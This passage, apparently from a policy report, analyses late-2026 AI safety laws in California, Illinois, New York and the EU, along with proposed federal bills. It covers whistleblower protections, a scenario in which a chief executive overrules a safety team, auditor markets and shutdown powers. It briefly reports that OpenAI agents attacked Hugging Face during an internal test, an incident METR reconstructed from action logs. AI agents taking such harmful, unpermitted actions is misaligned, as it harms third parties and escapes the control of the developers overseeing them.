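If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

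But a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer on another team who noticed the same danger wouldn't qualify, and neither would an embedded evaluator, who works for another organisation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Employees who don't qualify still have California's general whistleblower law, but it covers reports of lawbreaking, so it may not help much if releasing a dangerous model is legal.

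SB 53 also requires a large developer to let covered employees report concerns anonymously and to update them monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. An employee can therefore report the chief executive to the directors without the chief executive seeing the report through this process. However, a company could release a model before the directors read a warning about it, because the developer only has to share reports quarterly.

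Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the state's internal reporting duties as stronger. No section heading in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers whistleblowers, so AI staff there have to rely mainly on the state's general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, though a researcher in San Francisco might find it hard to use.

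### When the chief executive overrules the safety team

Suppose a company's safety team concludes that a new model's safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak and advises against release. The chief executive disagrees and releases the model a week later. The company is subject to all the state laws and has signed the accord and the European code.

If the accord's system is working, the team reports its finding to the independent board committee, which should ensure that the company fixes the problem. But the accord sets no deadline for the report, so the committee could receive it after the release, and the public learns nothing about the problem. The committee can stop the release only if the company's own rules or the rest of the board give it that power. OpenAI's safety committee has that power under the company's rules and its agreements with two attorneys general.

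California doesn't require the company to tell anyone outside about the disagreement before it releases the model. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time of release. The summary doesn't have to say that the safety team advised against release, but it must not be materially misleading. If the team's formal assessment found the safeguards inadequate and the company wrote that they were sufficient, the attorney general could sue. The company would answer that the chief executive had honestly and reasonably reached a different conclusion.

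If the company's framework prohibited a release without the safety team's approval, a chief executive who went ahead without it would break the framework, and the company could owe up to $1 million. SB 53 itself doesn't provide for an order to stop the release. A member of the safety team could report the violation to the attorney general, who may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. The report is exempt from public records requests.

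New York's requirements lead to much the same result. Its new office could ask questions if it heard about the dispute, but the 72-hour reporting deadline applies to incidents, not disagreements. If the model later caused a qualifying accident, the company would have to report it to New York sooner than to California.

From 2028, an Illinois auditor could find out that the chief executive had overruled the safety team. If this broke the framework, the auditor would have to report it, and a redacted version of the report would become public, possibly many months after the release. If the framework allowed the chief executive to decide alone, there might be no violation to report, although the auditor could still criticise how little authority the team had.

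The European rules come closest to making the company justify its decision in time. The company's report to the AI Office must explain why it accepted the risk and how it made the decision, so leaving out a formal objection from its own safety team would be hard to defend. The public might see only a summary. The Commission could ask for more evidence and, if its concerns were serious enough, order restrictions or withdrawal. That would probably take weeks or months, and the order would apply only in the EU.

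### What the Carnegie Endowment found

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines how California should implement SB 53. It starts from the problem that legislators who act before they understand a risk may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait for certainty may act too late to prevent harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. Companies design their own safety measures because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims.

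The report, published in November, calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says California must still strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It warns that early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports will affect how the state manages AI risks for years.

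These findings partly support the complaint from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Checking companies' claims requires people who can examine the evidence, and SB 53 gives the state summaries but no inspectors. The law can still be useful if the summaries help officials decide where to look, but it doesn't yet deserve much confidence as a check on individual releases.

Few people understand both AI and regulation, and companies and the state both want to hire them, though companies can usually pay more. For example, according to the Carnegie report's notes, one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

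### Cost, delay, expertise and box-ticking

Companies complain that complying with several sets of rules costs more than complying with one. The states have reduced this problem by copying one another's definitions, so a company can use much of the same framework everywhere. Where deadlines differ, it can follow the shortest. The revenue threshold exempts small developers. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.01% for one with $50 billion in revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026). This suggests they consider the cost bearable, though large companies may also like rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow.

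Delay is a weaker objection to the state laws than to European rules or any future approval system, because none of the state laws imposes a waiting period before release. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) notes that some companies have released models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. Europeans may lose useful tools as a result, including tools for repairing software flaws. A regulator, like a company's own veto holder, can limit this loss by setting a deadline and giving trusted defenders early access.

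The lack of expertise is a more serious problem. Malackowski and Malackowski write that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The audits start about 18 months after the law's signing, so universities and firms have some time to train people, and the prospect of annual contracts gives them a reason to. California is also trying to organise this market. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that an earlier version of SB 813 distinguished between checking that a system meets legal requirements and checking that it goes well beyond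 them. That version also provided for suspending auditors. A state that can remove bad auditors needs fewer experts of its own than one that inspects every model itself, but it still needs enough to recognise a bad audit.

Critics also worry that companies will produce documents without becoming safer. This is a real danger when legal compliance depends mainly on whether a company followed its own rules. Still, once a company has published a threshold, outsiders can ask why it is selling a model that crossed it, and a court can examine whether the company's answer was true. Minimum standards set by the state would reduce the danger further, because a company could no longer comply by promising almost nothing.

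LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require companies to report accidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept detailed records of its agents' actions. A company that deleted such records after a week could report an accident on time and still leave investigators with little to examine.

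### Proposals for a power to stop releases

In November 2026, California's government recommended going much further. Under the proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. Someone outside the company could then intervene before release, including during an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Most of these recommendations would presumably need new legislation.

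Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by 4 December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would provide for evaluations and a power to block models, but would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and allow the government to limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

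Whether a regulator must approve models before release or can only block them matters most when it is short of staff. Requiring approval then delays safe models along with dangerous ones, while relying on the regulator to object allows a dangerous model to go on sale if officials don't notice the problem in time. Government evaluators inside the company would make a blocking power more useful, because they could learn about a safety team's objection before the release.

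Prior approval protects the public better, but requiring it for every small update would be excessive. Congress could require it only for the most dangerous models and let the regulator block others when evidence of danger appears.

Most measures in the SAFE AI draft would be inactive for the first 18 months. A company that released a major model every 110 days could release about five in that time.
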